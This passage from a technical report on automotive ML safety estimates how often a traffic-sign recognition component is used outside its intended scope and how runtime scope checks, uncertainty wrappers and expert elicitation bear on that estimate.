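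### Replaced cameras and windscreens

Cars also change, for example when a garage fits a different camera, mounts the right one at a slightly wrong angle, or fails to adjust it after replacing the windscreen. Because these mistakes persist, even a low error rate matters.

Suppose garages replace the windscreen on 5% of cars each year and adjust the camera wrongly in 1% of these cases. After a year, 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the cars are out of scope, and so is about the same share of encounters. This uses up the entire allowance in the stop-sign example. If nobody corrects the mistakes, the share will be close to 0.0015 after three years.

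Software logs and garage records can show which camera and software version a car has. They are least complete for independent garages that don't report to the maker, where mistakes are probably most common. A maker could instead invite the owners of a few thousand randomly chosen cars to bring them in for inspection. The sample should consist of cars rather than encounters with signs, because one badly mounted camera is a single event however many signs the car passes.

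### Drivers who use a system on the wrong roads

The best-documented cases of out-of-scope use come from US investigations of driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In March 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with cross traffic but let drivers use it on them, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) notes that this highway had about 34 junctions and private driveways in five miles.

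The driver had switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and the automatic steering 2.4 seconds later, so the full system ran for only about ten seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It also listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. The crash closely resembled one in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The NTSB's report on that crash had already listed operational design domains and the lack of data on how much people use such systems (exposure data) as safety issues.

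More recently, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes of Ford cars using the company's BlueCruise system. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone. NTSB found misuse of the system and criticised Ford for letting it run at that speed.

Single crashes prove that a kind of use occurs. Reviews by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cover larger numbers of crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 191 Tesla crashes and set aside 85 because of outside factors or unclear information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be use in an environment for which the owner's manual warns of limitations, such as roads other than limited-access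 highways, or rain, snow or ice.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes. Investigators could not classify some of these, blamed some on another vehicle, and judged others unrelated to Autopilot. In 145 of the remaining 579, or a quarter, the car lost its grip on a slippery surface such as a wet road. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a role.

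It would be a mistake to conclude that a quarter of Autopilot use is out of scope. These figures give the share of out-of-scope use among crashes, and p_OOS is its share among all uses. If crashes are r times as frequent outside the intended conditions as inside them, and a quarter of crashes happen outside, then

share of use outside = 1 / (1 + 3r).

If crashes are equally frequent inside and outside the scope, the share of use outside it is 25%. If they are ten times as frequent outside, the share is about 3%, and if they are a hundred times as frequent, it is about 0.3%. The crash reports alone are not enough to determine r, so they are compatible with all these values.

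The count of crashes is incomplete. Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a suitable mobile connection and its antenna survives, and mostly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes set off airbags. Its investigators also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data system had never reported to the company.

To estimate the share of use outside the scope directly, researchers would have to observe ordinary driving. They could record a random sample of cars for a year and note the road type and weather whenever the system is on. Drivers who volunteer for such a study may behave better than others, especially if they know someone will watch the video. Logs that the car stores for every driver avoid this problem, if the maker keeps records of uneventful trips as well as crashes.

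An investigation into Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has the same gap. NHTSA began it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and widened it in March 2026. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports nine incidents, one of them fatal, and six more under review. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists sun glare and fog among the conditions. Nobody has counted how often these cars drove through fog without an incident, so dividing nine by 3.2 million would not give a useful probability.

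### Robotaxis and closed lanes

In a robotaxi, no driver can switch the system on in the wrong place, and the operator decides which streets the car may use. This should make the terms for place and misuse very small, but the car can still encounter unusual conditions within the permitted area.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Its robotaxis had done so several times in San Francisco and Phoenix (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*). In November, Waymo issued another recall, this time of all 4,488 of its cars, for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The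 Same Day*).

Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes three cars that drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

Whether these were out-of-scope uses depends on how Waymo defined its domain. If the domain covers freeways with all their roadworks, the cars failed inside it, and a representative test should have included closed lanes as often as they occur in use. If the domain excludes closed lanes, the cars left it by entering one. As with a road worker's hand-held sign, developers have to decide which definition applies before they count, or the same event could end up in both estimates or in neither.

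The recalls also show that incident counts alone do not give a failure rate. Three entries near Burlingame could mean a failure at one closure in ten or one in 10,000, depending on how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly. An operator could calculate this rate by logging every closure its cars approach, but a regulator cannot if it receives only reports of failures.

### Causes that nobody has recorded

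The sum of five terms covers only the causes that developers have thought of. People can learn something about the rest by inspecting a random sample of recorded encounters without a fixed list of causes in mind.

Suppose reviewers look at 50,000 encounters and find 22 that are out of scope. Twelve were in France and seven involved a wrong camera. The other three were a hand-held sign, a sign on a film set and a sign on a carnival float, each seen once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that occur exactly once:

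probability that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / n.

Here the estimate is 3/50,000, or 0.00006. The idea is that finding many kinds only once suggests that more remain to be found, whereas if every kind has turned up repeatedly, the list is probably almost complete.

The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort. If they treated each French town as a separate kind, and the twelve French signs stood in twelve towns, 15 kinds would occur once and the estimate would be 0.0003, five times as high. Repeat sightings of the same object lower the estimate, although the reviewers have learned nothing new. For example, if a car passes the carnival float three times, the float no longer counts as a kind seen once. To avoid this, the reviewers should count each kind only once per journey.

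The formula also gives only a best estimate, and a safety argument requires an upper bound. Developers can get an upper bound by splitting the sample. They use the first 25,000 encounters to list causes, then count how many of the other 25,000 are out of scope for a reason not on the list. If they find none, the binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 9.2/25,000, or about 0.0004, on the probability of such encounters at a confidence level of 0.9999, which takes up most of the 0.0005 available. To lower the bound for unlisted causes to 0.0001, reviewers would need to check about 92,000 encounters after completing the list.

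Reviewers also have to recognise out-of-scope encounters. A film set is easy to spot, but a camera mounted half a degree too low may produce images that look normal to a person. Reviewers will miss such a cause in both halves of the sample, so the bound will not account for it.

Both methods assume that future encounters come from the same population as the recorded ones. They can estimate the probability of rare things that already existed during the recordings, such as carnival floats. But inspecting more images from 2024 cannot reveal a sign that the authorities introduce in 2028, so developers have to ask the people who plan signs, roads and vehicles about such changes.

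## Detecting out-of-scope use in operation

Some cars will leave the scope whatever the developers plan, and so far the safety calculation has counted every encounter outside it as a missed sign. But a car can often detect while driving that it has left the scope, for example from its GPS position, and then slow down or ask the driver to take over. A test that detects this is called a scope check.

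### What a GPS check is worth

Let p_detect be the probability that the check raises an alarm, given that the encounter is out of scope. If the vehicle handles every detected case safely, only the undetected ones still count as failures. The bound becomes

p_unsafe ≤ p_test · (1 − p_OOS) + p_OOS · (1 − p_detect).

In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the out-of-scope encounters happen abroad and that a GPS check catches 99% of these. They give no credit for detecting anything else, so

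p_detect = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

With p_OOS at 0.0005, the undetected share is 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025. The test requirement is then

p_test ≤ (0.002 − 0.00025) / 0.9995 ≈ 0.00175,

compared with 0.0015 without the check. In a test on 100,000 images, the component may miss 127 signs instead of 106.

Kläs and colleagues publish a higher figure for this case, about 0.0025, because it also includes a check for wrong outputs inside the scope. They suppose that the component misses 200 signs in the test and flags 85 of these misses (42.5%) as doubtful. With so few cases, the lower bound on this share at a confidence level of 0.9999 is only about 30%. The table separates the two effects.

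| Checks in operation | Highest permitted p_test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 |
| GPS check only | 0.00175 |
| Flagging of doubtful outputs only | 0.0021 |
| Both | 0.0025 |

A better GPS receiver would hardly help this fleet. Even if the check caught every encounter abroad, the permitted rate would rise too little to change its rounded value of 0.00175, because the other half of the out-of-scope cases would remain.

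For a car that often goes abroad, the check matters much more. The commuter who meets 3% of stop signs in France had a bound of about 0.031. If GPS catches 99% of those encounters and the car has no other out-of-scope use, the bound falls to

0.0015 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0018,

which meets the target. The family that meets 8.7% of its signs on holiday would need a check that catches at least 99.3%.

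These averages assume that failures of the check are spread over all cars. If the missing 1% consists of cars with a broken antenna, 99 commuters in 100 are fully protected, and the bound for the remaining one is still 0.031.

### Checks on position, date and weather

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to check scope in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. A check can compare a known attribute, such as position, with a fixed limit, or calculate how similar the current data are to the development data.

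Developers can measure how well an attribute check works because they can produce out-of-scope cases on purpose. To test the GPS check, they drive across the border repeatedly and count how often the alarm fails. About 920 crossings without a failure would show a detection rate of at least 99% at a confidence level of 0.9999. They should use many cars and different crossing points, since 920 crossings by one car would test only one antenna. To test a rainfall limit, they can park cars beside an accurate rain gauge and compare the cars' readings with the gauge's.

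A map of stop signs can also show how many false alarms the check will raise. The specification for "public streets in Germany" excludes a 50-metre strip along the border, so the check will reject the German signs in that strip.

An attribute check detects only what its sensors measure, so it will miss a slightly crooked camera or a road worker's hand-held sign. Developers hope to catch such cases by comparing the images themselves with known data.

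### SafeML and the scope compliance uncertainty estimate

SafeML compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* divides the method into two phases. In the design phase, developers store statistics of the training data and choose a threshold. In the runtime phase, the system calculates the same statistics for new data and can reject the model's output if they differ from the stored statistics by more than the threshold.

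One way to measure the difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a single measured feature of the images, let F(v) be the share of images in which the feature is no higher than v. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_training(v) − F_batch(v)|, over all values v.

If a feature is below 2 in 30% of the training images and in 80% of the batch, D is at least 0.5.

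SafeML originally gave only a yes-or-no answer. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, converted the distance into a number between 0 and 1. They tested this on the public German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, with a network that classified 99.6% of clean images correctly.

Single pixels made poor features, so the study took 100 values from the network's last layer and condensed them to 11 features that kept at least 85% of the variation. It calculated the distance for each feature and averaged the results. The batch size of 50 images came from a separate analysis.

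To calibrate the estimate, Farhad and colleagues added artificial fog and frost to some of the images and assembled batches in which the share of misclassified images rose in steps from zero to 100%. They then fitted a curve that predicts a batch's share of errors from its distance. In operation, the system calculates the distance for the latest 50 images, reads the expected share of errors from the curve, and rejects the batch if that share exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit at 0.5, which they call arbitrary.

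They tested the estimate on new images with three combinations of corruptions. The table gives the results for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A batch is bad if the network got more than half of its images wrong.

| Corruptions in the test | Batches rejected | Rejected wrongly | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 |
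| Motion blur and defocus blur | 13 | 5 | 0 |

The numbers are small and not quite consistent. The number of bad batches caught plus the number missed should be the same for all six distance measures, but in the fog-and-frost test this total ranges from 8 to 12.

With the limit at 0.4, the estimate rejected 139 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed 15 bad ones. SafeML with its earlier fixed threshold rejected 89, 72 of them wrongly, and missed 97. The new estimate did clearly better but still missed about one bad batch in nine.

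The experiment also provides little evidence about scope in the sense of the stop-sign example. Fog and frost on a German street are inside the scope, so the estimate mainly detects poor images. The error rates it is meant to detect are also far higher than a safety target would allow. If the miss rate rose from 0.2% at home to 5% abroad, the component would be far too dangerous to use, but a batch with 5% errors would count as good in the experiment.

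Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* shows how much the result depends on the choice of outside data. The estimated probability of out-of-scope use ranged from 0 to 0.112 for ten batches of German traffic signs and from 0.88 to 1.00 for ten batches of house numbers. This separation is almost perfect, but telling house numbers from traffic signs doesn't require a sophisticated method.

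The other demonstration used a model that detects people, with everyday photographs as the known data and street scenes from another collection as the unknown data. The everyday photographs scored between 0.012 and 0.152, and the street scenes between 0.434 and 0.466. The gap is still clear, but with the 0.5 limit from the traffic-sign experiment, the system would have accepted all ten batches of street scenes, even though the two collections probably differ more than French and German stop signs do.

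### The uncertainty wrapper

An uncertainty wrapper combines a scope check with an estimate of how much the current conditions impair the model. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced this kind of wrapper. It surrounds an existing model without changing it and gives, for each output, an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong.

For the quality part, a decision tree uses conditions such as rain, darkness and a dirty lens to divide the scope into groups of situations with similar error rates, for example "dry and light" or "heavy rain at night". Developers then count the model's errors in each group, using a representative sample that was not used to build the tree, and calculate an upper confidence bound on each group's error rate. The bound for the current group is u_quality.

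The scope part estimates the probability u_scope that the current use is outside the scope. The combination can be derived in the same way as the safety bound, again assuming certain failure outside the scope:

u = 1 − (1 − u_quality) · (1 − u_scope).

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel illustrate the wrapper with a component that reports a 50 km/h speed limit in three situations. The confidence level is 99.99%.

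| Case | Position | Rain | Upper bound on the error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New York | None | 100% |
| B | Mannheim, Germany | None | 0.2% |
| C | Mannheim, Germany | 7 mm per hour | 1.7% |

In the example from *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering*, the scope is passenger cars in Germany. New York is outside that scope, so u_scope is 1 and u is also 1, however clear the image is. In Mannheim, u_scope adds no visible uncertainty, and the bound depends on the rain.

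The dry and wet cases may differ partly because of the amount of data. As in the stop-sign test, a bound of 0.2% requires at least 4,600 images even with no errors, whereas a bound of 1.7% requires only about 540. With few rainy images, the bound for the wet case would be high even if rain did not make errors more likely.

The low bound in Mannheim also needs a correction, because GPS can confirm the country but not the camera or the design of the sign. If 0.025% of encounters are out of scope for reasons that GPS cannot detect, developers should set u_scope to at least 0.00025 whenever the position is in Germany. This would raise the bound from 0.2% to about 0.225%.

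More images of the same sign do not reduce the uncertainty about whether the component is being used out of scope. If each of ten successive images had a 1% probability of being out of scope, multiplying the ten values would give a probability that is far too low, because all ten images come from the same car in the same country. Groß and colleagues warn that errors in successive images usually depend on one another, and they avoid such multiplication in their version of the wrapper.

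With a decision tree, a small change in one measurement can move an image into another group and abruptly raise its bound. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* compares five smoother methods in a simulated pedestrian-detection task. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but all five methods are harder to interpret than a single tree and require more computation.

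Developers sometimes leave out the scope check. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for models that classify blood cells. They left out the scope check because all their samples, taken from 100 healthy donors, came from the intended scope. That was reasonable for the study, but doctors use such cell counts to look for immune disorders, and a sick patient's blood may differ from anything in the sample. Jöckel and colleagues suggest that a scope check could use age, sex and the usual range of the measurements.

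### Why similarity checks earn no numerical credit

Kläs and colleagues recommend similarity checks but question whether to include them in the safety calculation. Developers have a representative sample from inside the scope, so they can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. They have no such sample from outside the scope, so they cannot measure p_detect in the same way. They can compare detectors on a public data set, but this does not give an absolute value for p_detect.

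Suppose a detector flags 99% of images from unsuitable cameras and 10% of images from France. If the two causes are equally common, p_detect is about 0.55. If France accounts for 90% of out-of-scope encounters, p_detect falls to about 0.19, even though the detector is the same. A cause that nobody has thought of could lower p_detect further, and nobody can test the detector on it in advance.

Elementary probability theory supports this argument. Let d be the total variation distance between images from inside and outside the scope, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one set of images. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. The images that a detector flags are also a set, so for every detector that uses only the image,

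detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + d.

If streets around Salzburg look so much like Bavarian ones that d is 0.05, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% can detect at most 6% of the Austrian encounters. More training data or a larger network cannot raise this limit. The limit does not apply to GPS, because position provides information that the image lacks.

The inequality also explains why SafeML uses batches. Two populations that are hard to distinguish using one image may be easy to distinguish using 50 independent images, so d is larger for batches. The increase is much smaller if all 50 images show the same junction.

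A detector could still work well if d were close to 1, but developers cannot tell from German images alone whether it is. Those images show which region the detector has to accept, but not how many foreign, future or badly recorded images also fall into it. If all of them did, p_detect would be zero, and no number of German images could rule that out. To guarantee a detection rate, developers therefore need either an assumption about out-of-scope images or a sample of them.

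Developers can obtain such a sample for some causes, so the position of Kläs and colleagues seems too strict if it excludes every similarity check. Suppose a maker deliberately misaligns cameras the way garages typically do, records 1,000 independent encounters, and finds that a detector flags 950. At a confidence level of 0.9999, the lower bound on its detection rate is about 0.92. If misaligned cameras account for 0.0001 of encounters, the maker can reasonably reduce this term to 0.000008. The reduction applies only to misaligned cameras, and only if the sample represents the mistakes garages really make.

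Numerical credit therefore depends on whether developers can sample the cause. They usually can for an attribute such as position, but much less often for the cases that similarity checks are meant to catch.

Recent research has not removed this difficulty. Hodge and colleagues' 2025 survey from the University of York advises engineers to set measurable requirements, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". This is good advice, but a true positive rate is always measured on a particular set of out-of-scope examples. The survey also finds that detectors trained on labelled examples from both inside and outside the scope tend to perform better than those trained without them, but that engineers often do not know beforehand what out-of-scope inputs they will encounter.

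Some methods in the survey generate artificial examples. One trains a network to produce images at the edge of the known data, and another combines several large image models to create pictures that resemble the known ones but differ in meaning. These examples can improve a detector, but they do not provide the missing frequencies, because the share of each kind of example depends on how the developers set up the generator and not on what cars encounter.

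Errors in the in-scope data can also weaken a detector. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detection methods in which performance clearly fell when the training labels were unreliable. The losses followed no simple pattern, and many methods could not distinguish out-of-scope images from in-scope images that the model had misclassified.

### Three monitors for landing aircraft

In 2026, Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor together on their runway detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach. The second measures the brightness, saturation, edges and information content of each image and flags extreme values. The third compares values inside the detection network with those it produced when it found runways correctly in training.

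The test contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images by a strict criterion. The table gives the results as shares of all images, except for the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
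| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught about half of the errors. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Only the monitor inside the network selected images on which errors were much more likely than average.

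The position and attitude monitor can still be useful despite its result, because its purpose is to enforce the scope. Dario and colleagues count every correct output it rejects against it, even if the aircraft was outside the permitted approach. The same measure would penalise a GPS check for switching off a stop-sign component in Strasbourg whenever the component would have recognised the sign. Switching the component off is still right if the developers have no French test results.

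A further experiment, with corrupted images, is more informative about similarity checks. The monitor of image properties flagged nearly every image with added noise. It flagged only 19.4% of images with a medium frosted-glass blur, hardly more than the 19.1% it flagged among the original images, even though this blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%. The same monitor's p_detect would therefore be anything from 0.19 to almost 1 depending on the corruption, which is the difficulty that Kläs and colleagues describe.

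Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another but reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

### The cost of false alarms

Because out-of-scope use is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of out-of-scope encounters and wrongly flags 1% of in-scope encounters. In a million encounters with a p_OOS of 0.0005, it will raise 450 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so more than 95% of its alarms will be false.

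A driver who encounters 210 stop signs a year would get about two false alarms in that time and one correct alarm every ten or eleven years, which may be tolerable. At a false alarm rate of 31%, the combined rate for the three landing monitors, the driver would get about 65 false alarms a year, and most drivers would soon ignore them or switch the system off.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per image or per encounter with a sign. If the detector checks 30 images of each sign, wrongly flags 1% of them and raises an alarm after a single flag, up to 26% of signs could cause a false alarm. The true figure will be lower because successive images are alike. Developers should therefore measure false alarms per encounter, as they do misses.

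False alarms can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes suddenly for no visible reason may be hit from behind. In the example, the detector catches 450 out-of-scope encounters but causes 10,000 unnecessary reactions. If more than about one in 22 of these unnecessary reactions creates a danger as serious as a missed sign, the detector does more harm than good. This calculation assumes that the component misses every sign outside the scope. If it misses only one in ten, the limit falls to about one reaction in 220.

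### What the vehicle does after an alarm

Kläs and colleagues note that, besides slowing down and asking the driver to take over, the vehicle can switch to a less capable algorithm that engineers have proved safe, or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the side of the road. For a stop-sign component, a mild reaction may be enough. The car could treat every junction on its map as if it had a stop sign, which would make trips slower but would not depend on recognising the sign.

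The bound for the component leaves out detected cases because a flagged miss does not count as a component failure, but engineers still have to include these cases in the calculation for the whole vehicle. With the GPS check, the commuter's car flags 2.97% of its stop signs and has a remaining failure probability of about 0.0018. If the whole vehicle had to meet the target of 0.002, the driver could overlook no more than about one flagged sign in 120. A driver may not be that reliable after half an hour of watching the car drive itself.

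The methods also differ in how much warning they give. A car with a planned route can alert the driver to take over several minutes before it reaches the border. A similarity check gives no advance warning, and one that works on batches of images may raise the alarm too late. In the German benchmark that Farhad and colleagues used, the camera recorded about 30 images of each sign during the approach. A batch of 50 consecutive images therefore covers nearly two signs, so the car could pass its first foreign stop sign before the batch contained enough foreign images to raise an alarm.

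The reaction can also depend on how uncertain the output is. With an uncertainty wrapper, the car might continue normally at an uncertainty bound of 0.2%, slow down and consult its map at 1.7%, and stop using the component at 100%. Farhad and colleagues suggest a stricter limit near schools for a pedestrian detection system.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers also plan what happens after the immediate reaction, including how they will assess the alarm and correct its cause. If the car stores the images that triggered each alarm, reviewers may find a cause missing from their list, such as a new sign design or a batch of faulty cameras. They can then estimate how common it is, and either add it to the scope and the test or build a specific check for it. A year without alarms would be weak evidence that the cars had stayed in scope, because a detector raises no alarm for the cases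 it misses.

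## Expert judgement and the argument that the estimate is dependable

For future changes, such as a new sign design, developers depend on expert estimates, and Kläs and colleagues require these to be "sufficiently pessimistic" for the stated confidence level. An assurance case that uses an out-of-scope probability of 0.0005 therefore needs an argument that this figure is high enough. The argument has five premises:

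- People can decide whether any given encounter is in scope.
- The list of ways out of the scope is complete enough.
- Each rate taken from data has an upper bound based on a relevant population.
- Each value taken from experts is pessimistic enough.
- Someone will notice changes before p_OOS(t) passes its limit.

If any of these is false, the real p_OOS may be above 0.0005 even though every calculation is correct.

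### Deciding what is in scope

If two people independently sort the same 92,000 randomly chosen encounters and never disagree about which are in scope, the share of all encounters they would disagree about is at most 0.0001, at a confidence level of 0.9999.

However, two people who look at the same images can agree and both be wrong, because neither can see whether an authority ordered a sign or whether the camera sits half a degree too low. Developers can check such attributes against road records and garage measurements, and count every encounter that remains undecided as out of scope. But if the road authorities have no record for one sign in 1,000, the undecided encounters alone add 0.001 to p_OOS, twice the whole estimate. It would then be better to extend the scope to every sign that looks official, ordered or not, and to test the component on those signs too.

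### Finding the ways out

Developers can look for causes that cannot be identified from recorded encounters by asking people who plan roads, repair cars or run fleets to list what might go wrong.

If two groups list causes separately, the overlap between their lists also gives some idea of how many causes both have missed. Suppose one group lists 20 causes, the other 15, and 12 appear on both lists. A formula that biologists use to count wild animals gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 causes. The groups have found 23 between them, so about two are missing.

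The formula assumes that the groups overlook causes independently. Engineers with the same training tend to overlook the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes the list look more complete than it is. A road planner and a garage owner probably differ more in what they overlook than two camera engineers do. The formula also counts causes, not how often each is encountered, and a single missing cause could be more common than all the others together.

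The list of causes can be incomplete as long as the missing causes are rare in total. Developers can show this by inspection for causes that already exist. For future causes, they can only reserve part of the allowance and make sure that someone watches for changes.

### Evidence from before a change

The best support for an estimated rate is a count from a random sample of the fleet's own encounters. But before a new car goes on sale, the only records come from an earlier model, whose owners may have driven in different places than the new car's owners will.

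Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that assessors usually either reuse such evidence in full or discard it. They propose conservative Bayesian inference instead. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a full probability distribution over the unknown rate, and updates it with evidence. Few assessors could defend every detail of such a distribution. In the conservative version, assessors state only a few beliefs, and the calculation finds the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues, had already extended the method to an automated vehicle that moves to a new environment.

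In the 2026 example, a vehicle has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessors are 80% confident that its failure probability per driving scenario is at most 0.0001 in each half of the year. They are also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They want to support the claim that the summer failure probability is at most 0.001.

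After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst-case confidence of 0.844. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from winter raise it to 0.899. More winter driving would add little, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

These figures seem too high. One prior that fits the stated beliefs gives an 80% chance to a summer failure probability of 0.0001 and a 20% chance to one just above 0.001. After 200 successes, the confidence in the claim is then

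0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.827.

The worst case cannot be 0.844, because it cannot be better than the result from one permitted prior. A similar check with the winter evidence included gives about 0.85 instead of 0.90. The method is sound, but anyone who wants to use it should recalculate the example first.

Developers can apply the same formula to p_OOS, with out-of-scope encounters in place of failures. Suppose they are 80% confident that the new fleet's p_OOS is at most 0.00005, and want a confidence of 0.9999 that it is at most 0.0005. They then need about 17,400 encounters from the new fleet, all in scope, compared with 18,400 under the ordinary calculation, which uses no prior belief. Confidence is a degree of belief in the first calculation and a long-run frequency in the second, but the comparison shows that a moderately strong belief contributes little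 when the required confidence is so high.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites a 2024 variant by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that starts from prior confidence that the software has no faults. Nobody would have that confidence in a learned model, but developers may well be confident that a particular way of leaving the scope is impossible, for example that a shuttle on a fenced site will never reach a public road.

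For an ordinary car, old records cannot replace new ones. Once the car is on sale, new records accumulate quickly. If 6,000 cars each encounter 210 stop signs a year, together they pass 18,400 signs in less than a week. A week in November would miss the summer holidays, so the maker still needs a year of data for a full answer. Until then, it could limit the component to giving warnings and leave the driver responsible for stopping.

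### Asking experts for probabilities

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, consider expert judgement unnecessary for things that people can observe and most useful for things they could measure in principle but not in practice. They add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. For p_OOS, this makes drivers' misuse of the system a poor subject for expert estimates, and developers should measure it if they can. How garages treat cameras is a slightly better subject, provided that the question is precise. "How likely is a misaligned camera?" is too vague, so it would be better to ask "Of 10,000 cars of this model in December 2027, how many will have a camera outside the tested tolerance?", because someone could check the answer.

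Kläs and colleagues refer developers to a 2006 book on eliciting probabilities by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues. O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley also developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a package of documents, templates and software for obtaining a probability distribution from a group of experts. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, British guidance on estimating how long patients will survive, adapts the same framework. For the camera question, the procedure would run as follows:

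1. A facilitator gives the experts a dossier of the evidence, such as garage invoices and inspection results.
2. The experts learn to express their beliefs as probabilities and practise on another question.
3. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, a median (a value that the true number is equally likely to be above or below) and quartiles, which divide each half in two again.
4. The facilitator shows everyone the answers, and the experts discuss why they differ.
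5. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the facilitator fits a curve to the result.

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2018) argues for such procedures on the grounds that people can exercise judgement carefully and scientifically even though it is always subjective. In safety work, however, the bound depends on which curve the analyst fits to the experts' answers. Suppose the group settles on a median of one car in 10,000 and is 95% sure that the number is no higher than three. The safety calculation needs a limit that the experts would be at least 99.99% sure of. For the same answers, a normal curve puts the 99.995% point at about 6 cars in 10,000. A lognormal curve, which rules out negative numbers and falls more slowly on the high side, puts it at about 13. Some curves that fall more slowly still put it above 10,000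 cars in 10,000, and so give no useful limit.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's "classical model" tests the experts before using their answers. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For a panel on cameras, the analyst might ask how many windscreen replacements at a certain garage chain ended in a failed camera adjustment last quarter. General-knowledge questions can't replace these calibration questions. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on questions such as the population of Venice, and that their answers to such questions don't predict how well they do in their own field.

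For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The true values should fall into the four resulting intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that really fall into them over n questions, the analyst calculates

2n · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

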